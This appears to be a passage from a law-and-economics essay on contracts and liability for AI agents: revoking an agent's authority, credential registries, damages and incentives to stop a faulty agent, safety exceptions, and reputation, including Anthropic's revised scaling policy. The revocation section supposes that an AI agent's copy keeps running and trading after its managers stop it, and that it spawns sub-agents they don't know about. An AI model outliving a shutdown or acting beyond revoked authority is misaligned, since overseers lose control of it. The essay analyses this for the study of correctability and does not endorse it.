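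B2C2 sued and won. The court held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades, because its own terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that B2C2 should have recognised. The majority replied that a program has no knowledge, so the court had to consider what the programmer knew up to the time of the trades. The programmer had not expected anyone to trade with B2C2 at that price by mistake. Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented and would have let the reversal stand, because any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen that something had gone badly wrong.

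Quoine was able to reverse the trades but had no right to, so the court treated the reversal as a breach even though the exchange was correcting a real error in its own system. A factory that cancels a faulty order could be in the same position. However, the programs in *Quoine* were deterministic. They did what their programmers had set them to do, and the same inputs always produced the same result. The majority's test is harder to apply to an agent built on a large language model, because its developer doesn't write out its prices in advance and the operator may have given it only a paragraph of instructions. The case leaves open whose knowledge would count for such an agent.

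### The power to revoke and the right to revoke

A principal can nearly always dismiss an agent, even after promising not to. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent's actual authority ends when the principal revokes it and the agent has notice, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. Suppose a factory promises to keep a human buying firm on until December, but revokes the firm's authority in March. Once notified, the firm can no longer place orders for the factory, but it can sue for its lost fees because the factory broke the contract.

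Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's principal drafter, wrote that "only the principal can assess how best to further the principal's own interests". Desai and Riedl quote this in discussing agents that overspend. It also helps explain the rule on revocation, because an agent that could keep its authority against the principal's wishes would be pursuing its own idea of the principal's interests.

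A human agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions and must stop acting for the principal when told to, which is close to what safety researchers ask of a correctable AI. Companies deal with such agents every day because they expect the principal to be responsible for the deal. Christiano's separation argument describes an arrangement already normal in commerce between people.

Revoking an agent's authority affects only future deals. After the factory's agent has agreed to buy the parts at 60, the managers can withdraw its authority, but the factory will still owe 60. The supplier needn't object to the withdrawal as long as it has a remedy if the factory doesn't pay.

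### When the counterparty has not heard

*Apparent authority* can outlast actual authority. It ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorised. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879, a husband had let a tradesman believe that his wife could buy goods on his account. The husband then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the tradesman didn't know and went on supplying her. The court held the husband liable for the goods.

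A factory may have to pay for an order that its AI places after managers have revoked the AI's authority. A court that regards the program as a tool could reach this result without relying on the doctrine of apparent authority, because the order came from the factory's account and the supplier had no reason to doubt it.

| Situation when the managers stop the agent | Does the factory owe 60? |
| --- | --- |
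| It has not agreed to anything | No |
| A copy keeps running and places an order, and the supplier has no reason to doubt it | Usually yes |
| A copy keeps running and places an order, but the supplier already knows that the managers have stopped it | No |
| The supplier has already accepted its order | Yes |

AI makes the most difference in the second row. A factory that dismisses a human buyer can write to a few dozen suppliers that week. An AI agent might deal with thousands of counterparties in an hour, through sub-agents that the managers don't know about. The factory remains exposed until each counterparty learns that the agent has lost its authority, and every counterparty has to question whether the agent it is dealing with still has any.

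### A registry of revoked agents

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each AI agent under the name of an identified person or company. The agent would carry a credential, a signed digital record of what it may do and for how long. Before accepting the agent's order, a counterparty's system would check the credential against signed records from the register, including any revocation.

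When the managers revoke the agent's authority, the system that manages its credentials notifies the counterparties' systems directly and then records the revocation on the register. The revocation also cancels every credential the agent has passed to its sub-agents. Some counterparties may be offline and miss the message, so each credential also has an expiry time.

Suppose the agent receives a credential at 9.00 that is valid for ten minutes, and the managers revoke it at 9.03. A supplier who hasn't heard could still accept an order until 9.10, when its system would start refusing them. The factory is therefore exposed for seven minutes at most, and its contract with the supplier can settle in advance who pays for an order placed during that time. The contract can also treat an entry on the register as notice to the supplier. A supplier who had agreed to check credentials and then accepted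 a revoked one would struggle to show that it had reasonably relied on the agent.

Shorter-lived credentials reduce the exposure but must be renewed more often, and an agent that loses contact with its home system soon becomes unable to trade. Blycha and colleagues have not yet published measurements of how much delay the checks would add. They say their claims about preventing particular failures are design claims that still need a formal specification. Simulations were under way when they wrote. Participants could still choose to stay outside the system, and an entry on the register might not count as notice to third parties unless legislators made it so.

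The contract could also delay a principal's revocation of an agent's authority. AULA would enforce any agreed notice period before the revocation took legal effect, and it would let the parties limit how far an automated safeguard could narrow the agent's authority. If a factory had accepted a one-day notice period, its agent's credential might stay valid for most of a day after a fault appeared. The factory's managers would then want to be able to shut the program down at once, even if the credential was still valid.

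Desai and Riedl expect ordinary online commerce to solve part of the problem without a new register. An AI agent can usually buy something only by sending a properly formatted request to the seller's system. The seller decides what the request must contain, and could require the principal's name and the agent's spending limit. In one example, an AI finds a record player for $399 and asks the customer for approval before it pays. A seller who receives proof of that approval has little reason to worry about the agent's authority.

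### A power the factory cannot take back

The person who grants a power can't always revoke it. The American Law Institute calls the main exception a *power given as security*. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell certain goods if the borrower fails to repay a loan. The borrower can't cancel this power just before defaulting, because it exists to protect the lender.

Calling an ordinary agent's authority "irrevocable" does not make it irrevocable. The power must protect somebody's property or secure a duty beyond those that principals and agents ordinarily owe each other. The person granting it must also do so when that duty or property right arises, or in return for something. The power then lasts until somebody performs the duty, until using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or until the person it protects gives it up. The parties can agree otherwise.

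The factory could use such a power to win the supplier's trust. When the order is placed, the factory puts 60 into a bank account and gives the bank the power to pay the supplier once an inspector confirms delivery. The managers can't revoke that power, though they can still shut down the purchasing agent at any time. The bank may use software to make the payment, but the bank holds the power, since a program cannot hold one in its own right.

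This looks like the second program with no off switch that a correctable agent must not build for itself, but here the managers decide to give up control, and only of a sum of 60, not of an AI. They need to choose the sum carefully. If the agent has ordered ten times too many parts and the managers have secured the whole amount, the bank may pay for all of them before anyone can argue about the mistake.

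A power given as security suits promises of money or property better than promises about how an AI will run. The neighbouring power company could use one to secure a payment for each hour without protection, but not to make a suspended AI work again, because such a power changes only legal relations.

### What a court would order

If the factory breaks the contract, the usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to leave the supplier as well off as if the factory had kept the deal. If the supplier refuses the offer of 10 and sells the parts as scrap for 10, it can sue for the missing 50. If it wins, it has received 60 and spent 40, so it makes the 20 it expected. The factory has paid 50 and has no parts. For custom goods that nobody else will buy at a reasonable price, American law also lets the seller claim the full price and hold the goods for the buyer.

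The supplier might instead hand over the parts for 10 while insisting on its right to the rest. If it later wins 50, the factory has paid 60 for parts worth 90 to it, and its gain is 30, the same as if it had honoured the deal. Full damages therefore only just remove the gain from overriding the agent. If the managers think the supplier has a 70 per cent chance of suing and winning, they expect to pay 35 and come out 15 ahead, ignoring their legal costs. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a supplier will probably not sue if its legal bill would be above 50. Contract law makes the factory's promise more credible when the order is large enough to be worth a lawsuit.

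The parties can agree on damages in advance so the supplier doesn't have to prove its loss. But American courts won't enforce the agreed sum if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, and other common-law countries have similar limits. So the factory can't make itself perfectly trustworthy just by promising to pay a million if it cancels.

Paying damages doesn't require the factory to keep running its AI, although the prospect of paying may influence the managers' decision to stop it. A court can also order *specific performance*, which means doing what the contract requires. If the order is to pay for or deliver goods, a clerk can carry it out. The neighbouring power company might well want an order to restart a suspended AI, which would interfere with how the system itself is run.

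Common-law judges are reluctant to order a party to perform a contract. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket company had closed a loss-making shop although its lease required it to keep trading. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to make it reopen and left the landlord with damages. The judges did not want to supervise a business indefinitely by threatening to punish it for contempt. A judge would have at least as much reason to hesitate before ordering a developer to restart an AI it had suspended because it might be dangerous. Courts in Germany and other civil-law countries are more willing in principle to order performance, so the outcome may depend on which country's law governs the contract.

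At trial in *Quoine*, the judge found a breach but refused to make the exchange restore the bitcoin, whose price had risen enormously since the trades. He left B2C2 to claim damages.

An order not to do something, like the one sought against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, is easier to supervise than an order to do something. To obey it, a company may have to stop or retrain its agents, which is easier if they are correctable.

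### The operator owes the money and the developer disclaims it

The supplier's contract is with the factory, as the operator, and the developer has promised the supplier nothing. If the developer suspends the model, the factory still owes 60.

The factory may want the developer to share its losses. Its rights depend on the developer's terms of service. Desai and Riedl expect the terms for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as current software terms do. Those terms typically offer the service "as is" and make the customer responsible for checking its output. They also commonly cap compensation, often at what the customer paid over the previous year.

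Suppose the factory pays 5 a year for its agent, and a fault makes the agent order ten batches of parts instead of one. If the factory can't escape the contract, it owes 600. The nine extra batches cost 540 and sell for 90 as scrap, so the factory loses 450. If the developer's liability is capped at one year's fees, the factory could recover 5. The developer therefore bears almost none of the cost, even though it can retrain the model, while the factory can only instruct the model or switch it off.

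A supplier selling parts to a factory can ignore all this as long as the factory is solvent. But a power company that relies on one AI to protect its neighbour is promising something that the AI's developer controls, unless the developer makes a matching commitment or the company has a backup from somebody else.

A disclaimer between the developer and the factory doesn't take away the rights of outsiders who never agreed to it. But an outsider without a contract usually has to sue for some other wrong, such as negligence, and courts are often unwilling to award damages in such cases for purely financial losses like the supplier's lost profit.

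Developers and vendors can still face claims of their own. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. The alleged agent was Workday itself, a company that can consent, pay damages and change its software. The ruling came early in the case and concerned discrimination law, so it did not make Workday a party to its customers' contracts.

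California took another route when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues' summary of the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading public statements about safety. The complaint covers several incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. No court had ruled on the allegations when Blycha and colleagues wrote. The case concerns a developer's duties to the public, so even a complete victory for the state would not give the supplier a contract with the company that trained the factory's agent.

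## Does liability for a broken promise discourage stopping a faulty AI?

Under a contract, the factory's managers can still override their agent, but they may owe damages if they do. In the parts order, overriding gains them 50, so expected damages must reach 50 to cancel the gain. If courts enforce such contracts only half the time, damages of 50 still leave the managers 25 ahead on average. Damages of 100 would cancel the gain, but courts may reject that much as a penalty.

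In 1972, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called this kind of protection a *liability rule*. It lets a person override somebody else's right if they pay for the loss, whereas a *property rule* requires the right holder's consent first. A liability rule suits correctable AI because the managers can switch the agent off at once and settle with the supplier afterwards.

Software faces no legal penalties, as Riedl and Desai (2025) note in *AI Agents and the Law*, so liability for a broken promise affects only the people and companies behind an agent. Whether a faulty agent keeps running therefore depends on what stopping it would cost them. Liability that deters managers from breaking a promise out of greed also applies to managers who break it because they have just found a dangerous fault.

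### A stop that costs too much

The numbers in this example are invented. In the original order, a clerk could pay the supplier if the agent was off. Suppose instead that only the agent can complete the deal, because nobody else can install the parts. On the day of delivery, the managers discover a fault. If they let the agent carry on, there is a 2 per cent chance that it will cause a chemical spill and do 10,000 of damage to people outside the factory. The expected harm is 200. The factory expects to pay for only 30 per cent of any damage, so its own expected cost is 60.

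If the managers stop the agent, the parts are worth 10 as scrap instead of 90 in use. The factory loses its profit of 30 and the supplier loses 50, which makes a total loss of 80. Damages don't change that total, but they affect who bears the supplier's loss of 50.

| What the factory must pay for | Its cost of continuing | Its cost of stopping | Its decision | Risk above which it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
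| 30% of the harm, no damages | 60 | 30 | Stop | 1% |
| 30% of the harm, damages of 50 | 60 | 80 | Continue | 2.7% |
| All of the harm, damages of 50 | 200 | 80 | Stop | 0.8% |
| All of the harm, no damages | 200 | 30 | Stop | 0.3% |

If everyone's losses count, stopping is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 0.8 per cent, because the expected harm is then greater than the deal's value of 80. A factory that owes full damages but pays for only 30 per cent of the harm waits until the risk is above 2.7 per cent. Abolishing the damages brings its decision close to the right one, but only because it then ignores the supplier's loss as well as most of the harm, and the two errors nearly cancel out. If it paid for all the harm and owed the supplier nothing, it would give up a deal worth 80 to avoid an expected harm of as little as 30.

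The damages are useful because they make the factory take the supplier's loss into account. The factory keeps the faulty agent running because it doesn't have to pay for 70 per cent of the harm.

### Efficient breach when outsiders are at risk

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. Richard Posner and other scholars later developed the theory of *efficient breach*, which holds that a party should break a contract if doing so saves more than it costs the other side. If damages equal the other side's loss, a party will break the contract in exactly those cases.

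Overriding the agent to get the parts for 10 is not an efficient breach, because it only moves 50 from the supplier to the factory. Stopping the faulty agent is an efficient breach, because it avoids an expected harm of 200 at a cost of 80. But the simple theory considers only the two parties to the contract. When keeping the contract endangers other people, having to pay damages can deter a breach that would leave people better off overall.

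Daniel Friedmann and other critics of the theory object that a party who wants out of a contract should negotiate a release instead of breaking the contract and paying damages. But negotiation wouldn't protect the people near the factory, and could even undo a contract term meant to protect them. Suppose the contract excuses the factory from all damages if its agent is faulty. The managers prepare to stop the agent, which would cost the supplier 30. The supplier then offers the parts for 25 if they will run the agent anyway. The factory now expects to make 90 − 25 − 60 = 5 instead of 0 by stopping, and the supplier loses 15 instead of 30. The factory accepts, and outsiders bear the remaining 140 of expected harm. If the factory had to pay for all the harm, no discount the supplier could afford would change its decision.

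### Who pays for the harm in late 2026

An operator might bear only 30 per cent of the harm because some victims never discover what injured them, others can't prove it, and the law doesn't compensate every kind of loss. The operator may also lack the money. If the factory's entire assets are worth 3,000, it can't pay more than 30 per cent of 10,000. Legislators can reduce the first three problems, but a stricter law won't help against an operator that would go bankrupt anyway.

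The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim for defective software. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A claimant must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anybody was careless. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the directive also removes financial caps on liability and covers medically recognised psychological harm.

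However, only natural persons can claim under the directive. Someone who fell ill after the spill could claim, but the supplier and a neighbouring company that had to close for a week could not. Their claims depend on other law, which is mostly national. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in the second half of 2025.

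Member states have been slow to prepare. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by early December, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on similar rules for software and AI.

The United States has no comparable federal statute, and American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. Product liability traditionally doesn't apply to services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in twelve coordinated California cases about psychological harm. The same article states that a federal court treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but Mondaq's *How Generative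 AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* states that the court left the question open when it let the claims proceed. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

Eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those Meta had recently settled.

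Several proposals in Congress would make AI companies pay for more of the harm:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, covers hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.
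- A draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn is much broader. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers could face strict liability for financial loss as well as injury. Deployers who substantially modified a system would count as developers, and contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable.
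- A draft by the Democratic representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The Trump administration has also embraced liability to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to cause conflicts over who pays.

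The way the law divides liability affects which company stops the agent. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, the factory would have no financial reason to stop the agent. The developer could suspend the model, but it owes the supplier nothing and might lose only the factory's yearly fee of 5. It would then suspend the model at any risk above 0.05 per cent, far below the level at which stopping is worth the 80 it costs everyone together. The fear of losing other customers might make it wait for a higher risk. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. In this example, both companies would bear a share, because either can stop the agent.

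### Liability for keeping control

The new European directive also makes some manufacturers responsible for correcting their products after sale. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product remains within its manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A manufacturer can often escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale, but not if the defect comes from an update under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that can repair a dangerous model and doesn't may therefore have to pay for the resulting harm.

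This gives developers a reason to use their power to correct AI, but it might also tempt some to give that power up. A company that sold a model it could never update would still be liable for defects present at the sale, but it might not be liable for later ones. Kolt quotes a similar warning about applying agency law to AI, that if liability depended on how much control operators exercised, they could avoid it by not controlling their programs. One answer is to base liability on the control a company could reasonably have kept.

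Jones Day notes that substantially modifying or updating an older product after the deadline may move it from the old European rules to the new directive. A developer that finds a fault in an old model may then have to choose between leaving the fault and accepting stricter liability for the repaired version. Withdrawing the model would avoid that choice, but customers would lose the service.

### Insurance against the wrong event

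Insurance can pay for harm that a small operator can't afford to cover, but it can also remove the operator's reason to stop a faulty AI. If a policy covers all the harm and the factory has already paid the premium, letting the AI continue costs the factory nothing. The insurer can respond by raising later premiums, making the factory pay part of the loss, or refusing to pay if the managers knew about the fault and ignored it.

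Another gap is that standard liability policies for American businesses cover the harm a defective product causes but exclude the cost of withdrawing it. Companies that want recall cover have to buy it separately. A similar policy for the factory's agent would pay after a spill but wouldn't contribute the 50 needed to prevent one.

Marine insurers dealt with this problem long ago through the "sue and labour" clause, under which an insurer reimburses a shipowner for reasonable spending to prevent or reduce a covered loss. An AI insurer could do the same for the damages the factory owes when it stops. An insurer liable for the whole spill would gain by paying the 50 in damages to avoid an expected cost of 200. It would still gain if it also replaced the factory's lost profit of 30. The insurer would also have its own reason to check whether the fault was real.

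Insurers have been moving away from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help build an American market for AI insurance. Without such a market, operators have to pay for accidents and safety stops themselves.

### Paying less for a safety stop

The factory and supplier could also change how much the factory owes under their contract for stopping. If the risk is 2 per cent and the factory must pay for 30 per cent of the harm, it stops if it owes the supplier less than 30. Capping all damages at 20 would achieve this, but the cap would also apply when the managers simply wanted cheaper parts. They could then override the agent, save 50 and pay 20.

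A *safety exception* applies the lower price only when a principal stops or changes an AI for safety reasons. If that price is 20, a safety stop leaves the supplier 30 worse off than full damages would. A supplier that expects such a stop in one order out of twenty could make up for this by adding about 1.6 to its own price. It would also have a reason to make the parts in stages, or to ask about the agent's record before spending 40. Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that full damages can make people spend too much in reliance on a promise, because they get their money back whether or not the promise is kept.

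Many online services already reserve the right to suspend a customer's access over a security risk. This may protect an AI developer that suspends the factory's agent, but the factory still owes the supplier full damages unless its contract with the supplier contains a matching exception. A useful exception would have to cover suspensions by either the developer or the factory, and define which faults count. It should also require the factory to pay full price for any parts it keeps, so that the managers can't declare a fault and then take the parts for 10.

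### False claims of a fault

Managers could still use the exception to get out of a deal they regret. Suppose a rival supplier offers the same parts for 35. The managers declare their agent faulty, cancel the first order, announce a repair a week later and buy from the rival, saving 25. If a safety stop is free, they keep all of that saving, but if it costs 25 or more, they gain nothing. A charge between 25 and 30 for stopping therefore deters this false claim while still letting the factory stop when the 2 per cent risk is real.

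Trade agreements have long relied on a similar arrangement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study *escape clauses*, which let a country temporarily suspend a trade concession without breaking the agreement. In their model, two governments gain from keeping tariffs low, but each faces unpredictable pressure from its own industries. An escape clause lets a government under severe pressure raise its tariff for a while, pay a penalty and then return to the agreement. Otherwise, the government cheats and cooperation collapses. The institution only has to verify that the government paid the penalty.

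If the penalty for using an escape clause is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too large, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical countries would agree on a moderate penalty, and that greater uncertainty makes an escape clause more useful.

They support this with the record of world trade rules. Until 1994, a country using the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Countries used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used antidumping duties, a less burdensome measure against imports sold at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. Governments then made the escape clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of its use.

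The results cast some doubt on price as the whole explanation. Bown (2002) counts only 20 uses of the escape clause in the first five years under the new rules, about four a year and barely more than in the decade before. Countries imposed 333 antidumping measures in 1995–97 alone. Tilottama Raychaudhuri, by contrast, describes a steep rise in the use of the escape clause since the change. Antidumping remained available throughout, so a lower price may have little effect while an easier way out exists. The factory's managers also have easier ways out. If a safety stop is expensive, they can reject the parts as badly made or call the stop routine maintenance, and nobody outside learns about a real fault.

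The comparison with trade has limits. Either government may need the escape clause one day, so each tolerates the other's use of it, but the supplier never expects to use the factory's safety exception and so wants a higher price for the parts. The reason for a low penalty also differs. It keeps the agreement from collapsing under political pressure in Rosendorff and Milner's model, whereas in the factory's case it offsets the fact that the factory doesn't pay for harm to outsiders.

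### Getting someone else to check the fault

A price alone fails when a false claim would save more money. Suppose the rival offers the parts for 20, so a false claim saves 40. The price must be at least 40 to deter the false claim but below 30 to permit a real safety stop. The managers know whether the fault is real, but the supplier doesn't. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study the same problem between governments, each of which has private information about the political pressure it faces.

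An independent inspector could tell the two cases apart. The managers stop the agent immediately, and the inspector examines its records afterwards. The factory pays 20 if the inspector finds a serious fault and 50 otherwise. This arrangement works even if the inspector makes many mistakes. A false claim costs the factory at least 40 on average if the inspector catches at least two-thirds of false claims, and a factory with a real fault still stops the agent if the inspector wrongly rejects fewer than one-third of honest claims.

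Trade tribunals may be much stricter than that. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, counted 48 attempts to defend a measure under the World Trade Organization's general exceptions, which cover aims such as protecting health. Tribunals rejected 46 of them. The count doesn't show how many of those claims were honest, but a factory that expected an inspector to reject nearly every claim would keep its faulty agent running.

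The inspector also needs a clear question to answer. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) argues that the existing tests are too strict and that a measure should qualify if its main purpose is a permitted one. Under that test, a manager who stops a dangerous agent could still qualify even if stopping it also saves money. But companies can easily hide their motives. An inspector can more easily judge whether a fault existed and how much harm it threatened. *Safeguards and the Perils of Preferential Trade Agreements* describes a useful condition in world trade law's escape clause, which is that the trouble must result from unforeseen developments. Similarly, the factory shouldn't get the lower price for a fault it knew about when it signed the contract.

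A government can sometimes provide the outside finding. American contract law generally excuses a party when a government order prevents it from performing. If a safety regulator orders the factory to stop the agent, the supplier doesn't have to trust the managers. But a factory that stops before any order arrives may still owe full damages, so this rule gives managers a reason to wait for the regulator.

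Proving a fault can also be expensive for the factory. If the agent has already injured somebody, the inspector's finding may help that person's lawsuit. European courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a product was defective if a company refuses. A factory that fears being sued might prefer to pay the supplier the full 50 and keep quiet, even though other companies may be running the same model.

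## How far do reputation and internal rules bind an AI company?

A supplier may trust the factory even when a lawsuit would cost more than it could win, because the factory will need parts again. If the managers override their agent and pay 10 instead of 60, they gain 50 today, but suppliers may refuse their next order. AI developers' safety promises depend mostly on this kind of pressure, because they appear in policies and public statements that outsiders would struggle to enforce in court.

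### The value of the next order

Game theorists call this a *repeated game*. Suppose the factory orders one batch of parts each period and earns 30 on it as long as suppliers trust the factory. If it breaks a deal, all suppliers refuse its orders from then on and it earns nothing. The managers value later profits less than present ones. Their *discount factor*, written δ, is what a profit of 1 in the next period is worth to them now. If δ is 0.9, the next period's 30 is worth 27 today and the 30 after that is worth 24.3.

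Over all future periods, the trade that the factory would lose is worth 30δ/(1 − δ). The managers keep their word if this is at least as much as they would gain by breaking it:

30δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 50

This holds when δ is at least 50/80, or 0.625. If they would gain 500 by breaking the deal, δ must be at least 500/530, or about 0.94.

The result depends on suppliers finding out about a breach. With δ at 0.9, future trade is worth 270. If suppliers hear about only one breach in ten, the managers expect to lose 27 by breaking the deal, which is less than the 50 they gain, so they break it. The chance of discovery has to be at least 19 per cent to stop them. The number of suppliers who hear also matters. If the factory would lose only a tenth of its future trade, δ must again be about 0.94 to stop the managers, even though they still gain only 50.

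The managers also have to care about future trade, and δ includes the chance that there will be any. Managers who would value next year's profit at 0.95, but think there is a 40 per cent chance that the factory will have closed by then, have a δ of 0.57 and break the deal. It is worse still if everyone knows which order will be the last. The managers have nothing to lose by cheating on that order, so suppliers refuse it whatever happened before. The managers then have nothing to lose by cheating on the order before it, so suppliers refuse that one too, and so on back to the first.

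Finally, the gain from cheating must not suddenly exceed the value of the continuing relationship. If a factory has paid for a hundred orders with 50 at stake, that is little evidence that it would pay with 500 at stake. If δ is 0.9, it pays in the first case but not in the second.

Reputation can discourage a safety stop even more than damages do. If suppliers mistake the stop for cheating, the factory loses 270 in future trade, compared with 50 in damages. If a clerk can still send the 60, the managers can avoid this loss by stopping the agent and having the clerk pay. If only the agent can complete the deal, suppliers could punish for a shorter time. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that cartel members who can't directly observe each other's conduct can sustain their agreement with temporary punishments. Here, refusing two orders costs the factory 27 + 24.3 = 51.3, which is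 just enough to deter a breach worth 50. A factory that stops its agent because of a real fault then loses 51.3 instead of 270.

### Does fast AI progress shorten the future?

A developer might believe that within a few years one company will be so far ahead that it no longer needs anybody's trust. If the developer puts the chance of this at 40 per cent a year, its δ falls to 0.57, as it did for the factory that might close. The belief has this effect even if it is wrong. Progress can also make a promise harder to keep. A pledge to pause development is easy to keep while dangerous models are years away, but once they are close, a company that pauses while its rivals carry on can lose its place in the market.

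Growth has the opposite effect, because a good reputation is worth more in a growing market. With δ at 0.6 and flat trade, the factory's future orders are worth 45, so it breaks a deal to gain 50. If its trade grows by 20 per cent each period, those orders are worth 77, so it keeps the deal.

Reputation helps hold a company to a promise only if the company wants business from the people it made the promise to. A software firm that pays for a model every month can leave when the developer breaks a promise to it. Most people whom a dangerous model might harm buy little or nothing from its developer, so they can't put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere. They depend on employees, investors, journalists or politicians to object on their behalf.

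### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached certain levels of capability, such as being able to help make dangerous weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the old policy included a commitment to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that past a certain threshold, Anthropic would have stopped training a model unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

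Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. The company had struggled to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had moved slowly. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined them to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. One executive put the competitive reason more bluntly, telling TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

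The new version separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months and a published roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic calls these goals nonbinding and will grade its own progress on them.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on whether one means the text of its Responsible Scaling Policy or the stronger assurances its employees gave. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay that an Anthropic insider wrote in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy. The policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. But the essay concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". In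 the LessWrong discussion of the essay, an outsider replied that Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times, and had said that he should hold the company to it.

Anthropic did lose some trust over the change. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans. But most of these critics are not the customers Anthropic depends on.

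Anthropic also kept several promises. In May 2025 it activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 it published a report for Opus 4.6. By April it had met two of its new roadmap goals. Anthropic (2026) lists small failures the company found in its own conduct in 2024. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and the company responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

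This record fits the repeated-game model fairly well. Anthropic kept the promises it could keep alone at what it calls reasonable cost, and dropped the one that might have stopped its main business. But Anthropic also had trouble measuring capabilities, which would explain the change too, and one company's history can't show which reason mattered more.

### OpenAI threatens to cut off Cursor

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop providing its models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company two weeks earlier. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and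 said it would not give Cursor its future models.

OpenAI used a right in its contract with Cursor to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. It gave the longest notice the contract provided, about eleven weeks. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, still felt let down. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes him as saying that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Cursor could bear the loss because it didn't depend on one supplier.

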